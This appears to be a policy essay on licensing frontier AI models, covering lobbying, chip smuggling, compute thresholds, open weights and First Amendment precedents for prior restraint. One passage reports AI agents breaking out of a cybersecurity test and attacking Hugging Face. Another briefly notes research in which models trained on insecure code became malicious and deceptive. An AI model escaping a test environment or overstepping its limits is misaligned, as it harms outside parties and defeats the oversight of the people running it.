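|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Regulatory provisions of the FRONTIER Act; federal rules in place of state ones | California's SB 1047 in 2024; government approval before release, in Altman's 2025 testimony |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing; a power to block unsafe models | Replacing state laws with a weaker federal law |
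| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group | A single national standard | Connecticut's broad AI law of 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips | | Restrictions on chip exports |

The first entry comes from the Washington Examiner, via Amuse on X. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the trade group's campaign, and the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions the chip companies' lobbying.

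In September, Vice President Vance said he was uneasy that frontier companies themselves were asking for rules. A few days earlier, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said that federal rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and reduce the concentration of power. Rules that apply only to the leading companies do little to keep others out, unless legislators later extend them.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. Large developers may support these duties because they already meet many of them, or because they think them sensible. In 1586 the Stationers' Company asked the government to restrict who could print. None of the positions in the table includes a request to limit the number of developers,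 so the evidence of capture is weaker here than in the printers' case.

The industry has also lost several fights over state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed the bill that the CCIA had asked him to veto. On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published an outline of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. The CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

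### Training in other countries

A licensing law has little power over a developer that trains and sells its models outside the jurisdiction. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to foreign companies only if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

There is no good evidence yet of developers moving abroad to escape an AI licence. The nearest comparison is with Chinese companies, which the United States barred in 2022 from buying its most advanced chips. They could still rent time on those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

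In June 2025 Malaysia's government began checking a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had travelled there to build models on Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had also trained models abroad (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Import records indicate roughly how many chips a country has, but not how much training foreign customers do on them.

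The Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Running at full speed, that many chips would take about four years to perform 10^26 operations.

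The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are going to American companies and the supplier reports the transactions. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain licences, so it is too early to tell how many will comply.

The department says that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, but Epoch AI had described it in April 2026 as generally permitted. Much of this training, unlike the trade in smuggled chips, was therefore probably done by companies that thought they were avoiding the rules legally.

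### Smuggled chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that governments could give chips only to developers that accept oversight. A developer with smuggled chips could still train models without the regulator's knowledge. Chip smuggling to China gives some idea of how large this problem can be.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power. It is also 33 times the 20,000 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 58 days at full speed, although the smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners.

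Part of the estimate comes from indictments and news investigations, which describe chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s that were allegedly diverted or went missing. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. One involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so were not there, but nobody has shown in court that they went to China.

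Nobody can count smuggling directly, as was true of Britain's unstamped newspapers, so the rest of the estimate depends on how much goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of it, partly because they find similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Assuming every allegation is true, the total is about 1.1 million if investigators have found a quarter of the trade, or about 350,000 if they have found 80 per cent. Epoch AI discounted the weaker allegations and combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China.

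Customs data also suggest that servers may be smuggled from Malaysia to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, but errors in the records could explain some of it.

American prosecutors have brought more cases since Trump returned to office. The Department of Justice (2026) described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The two departments said that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations, but they announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

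In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. In October US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company for allegedly shipping $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024. Taiwan indicted nine people in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

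Arrests can deter other smugglers, but they often come long after the chips have gone. In the California case, the buyers may have had the servers for two years or more, long enough to finish several training runs.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open model released in a country that does not require a licence. Castro argues that American restrictions would therefore do little to stop determined criminals, who could use a foreign model instead. This argument is weaker the further open models lag behind the best closed ones.

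In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the frontier on average, based on scores from a range of tests. The gap may have changed since. Test scores can also overstate an open model's ability if its developer has trained it to do well on familiar kinds of question.

If foreign open models are three months behind American ones, a 90-day approval process would let them roughly catch up with the American model awaiting release. A delay of two or three weeks, like those of June 2026, would use up only part of the lead. But some open developers train on the answers of released American models, so holding back the American model might slow them too.

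A licence with a high compute threshold might not cover open models even if their developers were American. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as the largest published open model by training compute, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 that New York and California use. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its V3 model.

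### Models that developers never release

A licence that covers only public release would not apply to a model that a developer keeps to itself. It might even encourage secrecy, because a company could use the model for its own research while it waited for permission to release it. The benefit of internal use grows as AI takes over more research, and at Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the new code.

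Outsiders largely do not know how long developers use models privately, because they usually learn about a private model only when its developer chooses to tell them. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a version to the public about two months later, but it must have had the model for some time before the announcement.

Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who supports slowing AI development, has urged Congress to make companies disclose under oath which models they are training, how much computing power those models use, and whether any embarrassing safety test results remain unpublished. Legislators do not need to ask such questions about released models, for which developers usually publish at least some test results.

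AI models can harm outsiders even before they are released to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the next month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. A licence for public release would not have covered the test. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act would require regular reports on risks from internal use, but the regulator would depend on companies to report honestly.

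### How better algorithms weaken a compute threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26/g^t after t years. The time until it needs only a tenth as much is 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of g:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^25 operations are enough | Years until 10^24 are enough |
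|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The slowest of these rates is close to the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), found that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold reduction would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Their data covered models up to 2023 and left out many improvements that developers make after the main training run. The true rate may therefore be higher, but the gains of 6 and 16 times are much less certain.

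DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and beat the original GPT-4 on most published tests. It used about a sixth of the computation, if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. That implies efficiency rose nearly threefold a year, or more allowing for V3's better results.

Training thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions, a gap that became clear with OpenAI's o1. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would normally need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used much more computation to answer. Each answer would then take more computation, so a developer would still need a great deal of computing power to serve many users.

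A fixed threshold can miss even the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, as Rahman notes, so it would fall below the threshold in a law that set it at 10^26. OpenAI could still come under such a law because of a larger model, but the law's duties for individual models might not apply to GPT-5.

Some regulators could lower a threshold as algorithms improve. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold without a new law, but officials could not lower the one in the FRONTIER Act.

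Researchers disagree about where to set the limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of algorithmic progress.

### Can regulators find large training runs?

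The best argument that a licence could work is that frontier training needs enormous data centres. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group worried about catastrophic AI risk, states that these cannot be hidden, because satellites can photograph them and grid operators can see how much power they use.

Finding a data centre does not tell regulators whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, Britain and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check how much computation a developer has used. For now, regulators have to rely on the company's figures, or on inspectors and whistleblowers.

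Unlicensed development also gets easier to hide as it requires less computation. When a capability that once took 20,000 chips for 58 days needs only a tenth as many operations, 2,000 of the same chips can produce it in the same time. Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could also spread training over many small sites, although the cost rises steeply at the largest scales.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need chips to discover and test better algorithms, so restricting chips may also delay the discoveries that weaken a threshold. Frontier developers have also been doubling their training computation about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that continues, their newest models will still need data centres that are hard to miss.

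A compute threshold is more useful for controlling who reaches a dangerous capability first than for keeping it from everyone else. If regulators could detect training runs of 10^26 operations but not those of 10^25, and training efficiency improved 3 times a year, they would have about two years to prepare defences before an undetected run could match the capability. If efficiency improved 16 times a year, they would have ten months.

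## How frontier models differ from periodicals

A frontier training run fills a data centre, whereas a printing press could fit in a farmhouse. Most differences between models and periodicals make licensing easier to defend for models, though a few make it harder. If a developer challenged a licensing law, American courts would have to weigh these differences, because American law on official permission to publish grew out of the English system that lapsed in 1695.

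### What officials judge, and how often

An English licenser read manuscripts for heresy and sedition, so he had to judge opinions. The tests in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 measure a model's cyber capabilities, so officials don't need to consider what the model says about the President. This difference supports licensing models as long as the tests stay limited to such capabilities. Officials can also test a chatbot's politics, as they do in China's approval process.

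Retraining a model to pass even a narrow safety test might change how it talks about politics. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that developers poorly understand the side effects of training. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

Officials would also make far fewer decisions. The Stationers' register gained more than 100 titles a year even in the 1560s, and the censor of a daily paper has to make about 300 decisions a year. If eight developers each released two frontier models a year, officials would have sixteen to examine and could spend weeks on each, though the number of decisions would rise if each update needed approval. Each mistake would matter more, however, because wrongly refusing a model deprives millions of people of every answer it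 would have given, whereas wrongly refusing a book deprived readers of one text.

Data centres are large and expensive, so unlicensed training is harder to hide than a secret press, although smuggled chips and falling training costs make it easier. Models are also much easier to copy than periodicals, which required paper and labour for every copy, so a licence has to take effect before a model's weights are released or leaked.

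### What delay costs and what officials can undo

News loses its value quickly, so an editor who wins his case after a month has little left to sell. A frontier model keeps its value longer. A 30-day delay uses up about a twelfth of the time a model is competitive if that time is a year, and about a sixth if it is only six months.

Unlike an unpublished manuscript, an unreleased model can cause harm, because the company that developed it can already use it. In a news article reposted by Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that extra barriers to release would lengthen the period in which independent experts cannot examine these models.

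Officials could recall a printed book only by finding the copies, whereas the developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone at once. A customer's lawsuit claimed that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Hosted models therefore need prior approval less than books did, because officials can still act after release. But the power to withdraw them is more complete than a press censor's, since no user keeps a copy. Open weights are even harder to recall than books, so the case for prior approval is stronger for them.

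Frontier models can also cause harm more directly than periodicals. A pamphlet calling for rebellion does nothing until readers believe it and act, whereas a model connected to other software can carry out an attack itself, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face in July 2026. It may do so before anyone can respond.

Punishing developers afterwards still works for many harms. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung. If a court agrees with him, it can award damages, but no court can repair an attack that kills thousands of people. Prior approval is therefore easiest to justify for catastrophic risks, and a licence that also covered bad medical advice would need a separate justification.

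### What models and newspapers share

Models carry ideas, as newspapers do. People ask chatbots about history, law and politicians, and the answers depend partly on choices the developer made. Mark and Scher give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. A government that decides which models people may use gains some control over what they read, even if it is only worried about cyberattacks.

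Both can also embarrass the officials who license them. A newspaper can expose a corrupt minister, and a model can help a citizen search the minister's accounts or find weaknesses in government computers. Officials have reason to be too cautious with both, because approving something harmful would damage their reputation.

Licensing also tempts officials to favour friendly producers. In the 1660s the Crown gave its press licenser a monopoly over printed news. In 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon for declaring it a supply-chain risk, and its lawyers called the decision punishment for "ideological disagreement", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting*. Syracuse Law Review's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security* reports that the government had previously used this power only against foreign companies with alleged ties to hostile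 governments. Favouritism is easier when there are few frontier developers, because officials already know each company's politics.

### From Blackstone to *Near v. Minnesota*

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that liberty of the press meant freedom from restraints before publication, which lawyers call prior restraints. The government could still punish an author afterwards. Many of America's founders shared Blackstone's view, according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws abridging freedom of speech or of the press.

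The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In 1927 the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper whose attacks were partly antisemitic, claimed that a gangster controlled the city's gambling, that the police chief was taking part in graft, and that the county attorney was failing to act. The county attorney then asked a court to close the paper, and the judge permanently banned it.

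The Supreme Court overturned the ban by five votes to four. Under the Minnesota law, a publisher had to convince a judge that his charges were true and that he had good motives, or lose his paper. Chief Justice Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel. Hughes allowed for exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

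The national security exception is narrow. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers now use that phrase as the test.

In 1979, a federal judge found that the government had met this test when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. The case is the closest precedent for restricting dangerous technical knowledge, though no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that speculative risks from AI would meet the test, because the government had hard evidence of what a nuclear bomb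 could do but nothing comparable for AI.

### Film licences and newspaper racks

American law allows some prior approval. Former national security officials, for example, must submit their books for government review, which Castro says has led to years of disputes over delay. Several states required licences for films until the 1960s, and the rules courts imposed on those licences are the most useful precedent for a review of AI models.

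In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted it would have licensed the film, but a court convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the procedure made it too hard to challenge a refusal. The censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor they refused had to start the court case himself. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first ruling took four months and the final victory six months. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case.

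The Supreme Court left states free to require films in advance, but only with these safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court.
3. Any ban before the court rules must only preserve the existing situation, and must last as short a time as possible.
4. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

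Justice Brennan reasoned that a censor, whose job is to censor, may care less about free expression than an independent court. A film distributor might also give up on one state rather than pay for a long lawsuit, since most of the country had no such censorship. An AI company could not avoid a federal licence so easily, because it would have to give up American customers.

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film licensing procedure, which took 50 to 57 days before a case could reach a judge. The Court has not set an exact time limit.

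Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get the mayor's permission before putting vending racks on public property. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against the city because the mayor had almost unlimited discretion to refuse. A newspaper that needed his permission every year had reason to soften its criticism of him, and if he refused for political reasons, the newspaper would have difficulty proving it.

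People can bring this kind of challenge without ever applying for a licence, so an AI developer might not have to wait for a refusal. If courts treated deploying a model as speech, the New York licensing bill of 2025 would have been easy to challenge because its character test gave officials so much discretion.

### *Bernstein* and the export of encryption code

In the 1990s American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both, so he sued.

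He won in the trial court, where the judge treated even object code, the form a computer runs, as a protected language. A federal appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, but the panel replied that people also write source code for other people to read.

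The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, which it never decided. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein publish, while Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case. Either way, the ruling has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

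Later courts accepted that source code can be speech but still allowed restrictions on it. In 2001 another federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. *Bernstein* therefore gives AI developers a good argument for a right to publish papers and training code, but a weaker one for a right to release a finished model.

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, much as the State Department had used it against Bernstein. The Harvard Law Review notes that the current rules exempt software that has already spread widely, partly to protect free access to information. Anthropic might have relied on this exemption, but no court tested it.

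### Are training, weights and outputs speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them. A limit on running those algorithms on thousands of chips is harder to classify. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that a developer's choices of training data, goals and safeguards are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles. On this view, an official who told a company how to train its model could be interfering with speech. A government that only limited total computation would have a better case, because it would not be choosing what the model learned.

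Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. A model may have billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer cannot read their meaning. Supporters of open models point to *Bernstein*, and some compare weights to scientific data. Rozenshtein replies that people use weights mainly to run a model rather than to describe the world. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because they teach people how the model works. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had made the same objection, arguing that a padlock is not speech even though it is the best guide to its own mechanism.

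Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a government could not freely ban a video game by restricting its code. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation. The government could still win such a case if it had an important aim unrelated to the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

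The dispute over outputs is more evenly balanced. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its outputs are not speech and users have no free speech right to receive them. Salib (2024) also denies that outputs are protected speech, and warns that protecting them would threaten safety laws. Barthold answers that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Courts have protected readers' access to foreign propaganda even though its authors had no American rights.

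Mark and Scher take a position between these two. They expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to create, without giving the model any rights. This seems the most likely outcome for a student's essay or a campaign leaflet. Their prediction is less convincing for commands that a model sends to other software without anyone reading them, and some of the worst cyber risks come from such commands.

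Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death. More than a year later, in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, Navaroli (2026) was still answering journalists' questions about these legal fights.

### How strictly would a court examine a licence?

If a court decided that a licence did not restrict speech, the First Amendment would not bar the licence. If the licence restricted speech without regard to its content, the government would have to show that the licence substantially served an important interest. If the restriction depended on the content of the speech, the licence would face the strictest test and would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

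A compute threshold looks neutral about content, but it is only a rough guide to a model's danger. Testing whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon fits the danger much better, but a court might apply the strictest standard of review because the test depends on the content of the model's output.

Mark and Scher think a licence could pass even that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop an aid group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations the government had listed as terrorist. The Court did not require proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. By analogy, a court might accept limits on models that help people make biological weapons. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical about a future loss of control over AI, which is harder to demonstrate.

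Opinion is divided on how far the First Amendment limits rules on AI models. One Lawfare article, whose contributors disagreed about California's SB 1047, called the First Amendment objection to it weak, while another argued for applying the strictest standard to rules on language models. Even disclosure laws may face a challenge, since they make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case.

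### A 30-day model review under the *Freedman* rules

The June executive order's 30-day review, which comes before a developer shares its model with other trusted partners, is formally voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backs the review. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that informal official pressure on booksellers could amount to censorship, so a court might not accept that the review is voluntary.

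Suppose, then, that the review were compulsory and that a court treated releasing a model as speech. The published order would do badly:

| Requirement | What the order provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The government must prove its case | The NSA director decides which models are covered; nobody has to prove that a release would be unlawful | Fails |
| A licence or a court case within a short, fixed time | Up to 30 days of access, but no duty to approve the model or go to court | Partly meets it |
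| Only a brief ban before a court rules | No limit on how long trusted partners have the model before the public does | Fails |
| A prompt final court decision | No court procedure, and no rights that a developer could enforce | Fails |
| Clear limits on officials' discretion (from *Lakewood*) | A classified test and no published grounds for refusal | Probably fails |

The order's bigger weakness is that officials who still had doubts after 30 days could delay the release without ever explaining those doubts to a judge. The 30-day wait is probably a smaller problem. It is shorter than Chicago's 50 to 57 days, though the 90 days in the draft order that BGR Group described would have been much longer.

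A law could correct this. *Freedman* allows early submission, so that a court can settle a dispute before a film's planned opening. Suppose a developer submitted its model 60 days before launch and the government had to approve it or sue by day 30. If the developer replied by day 37, a court could follow a New York procedure for obscene books that the Supreme Court praised in *Freedman*, starting the hearing the next day and ruling within two days of its end. A five-day hearing would produce a decision by day 44, leaving 16 days for an appeal.

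Judges would need time to understand the technical evidence, and some of it would be classified. Developers often change a model in the last weeks before launch, so the version the court reviews might not be the one they release.

A model licence may not need these safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city did not need them for permits to hold events in its parks, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards for refusing a permit. A court that saw a model licence the same way would probably require published standards but not a deadline for going to court.

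If *Freedman* did apply, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be vulnerable, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a release for 45 days without going to court. Anthropic's draft bill, which would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model, comes closest to what the Court required for films.
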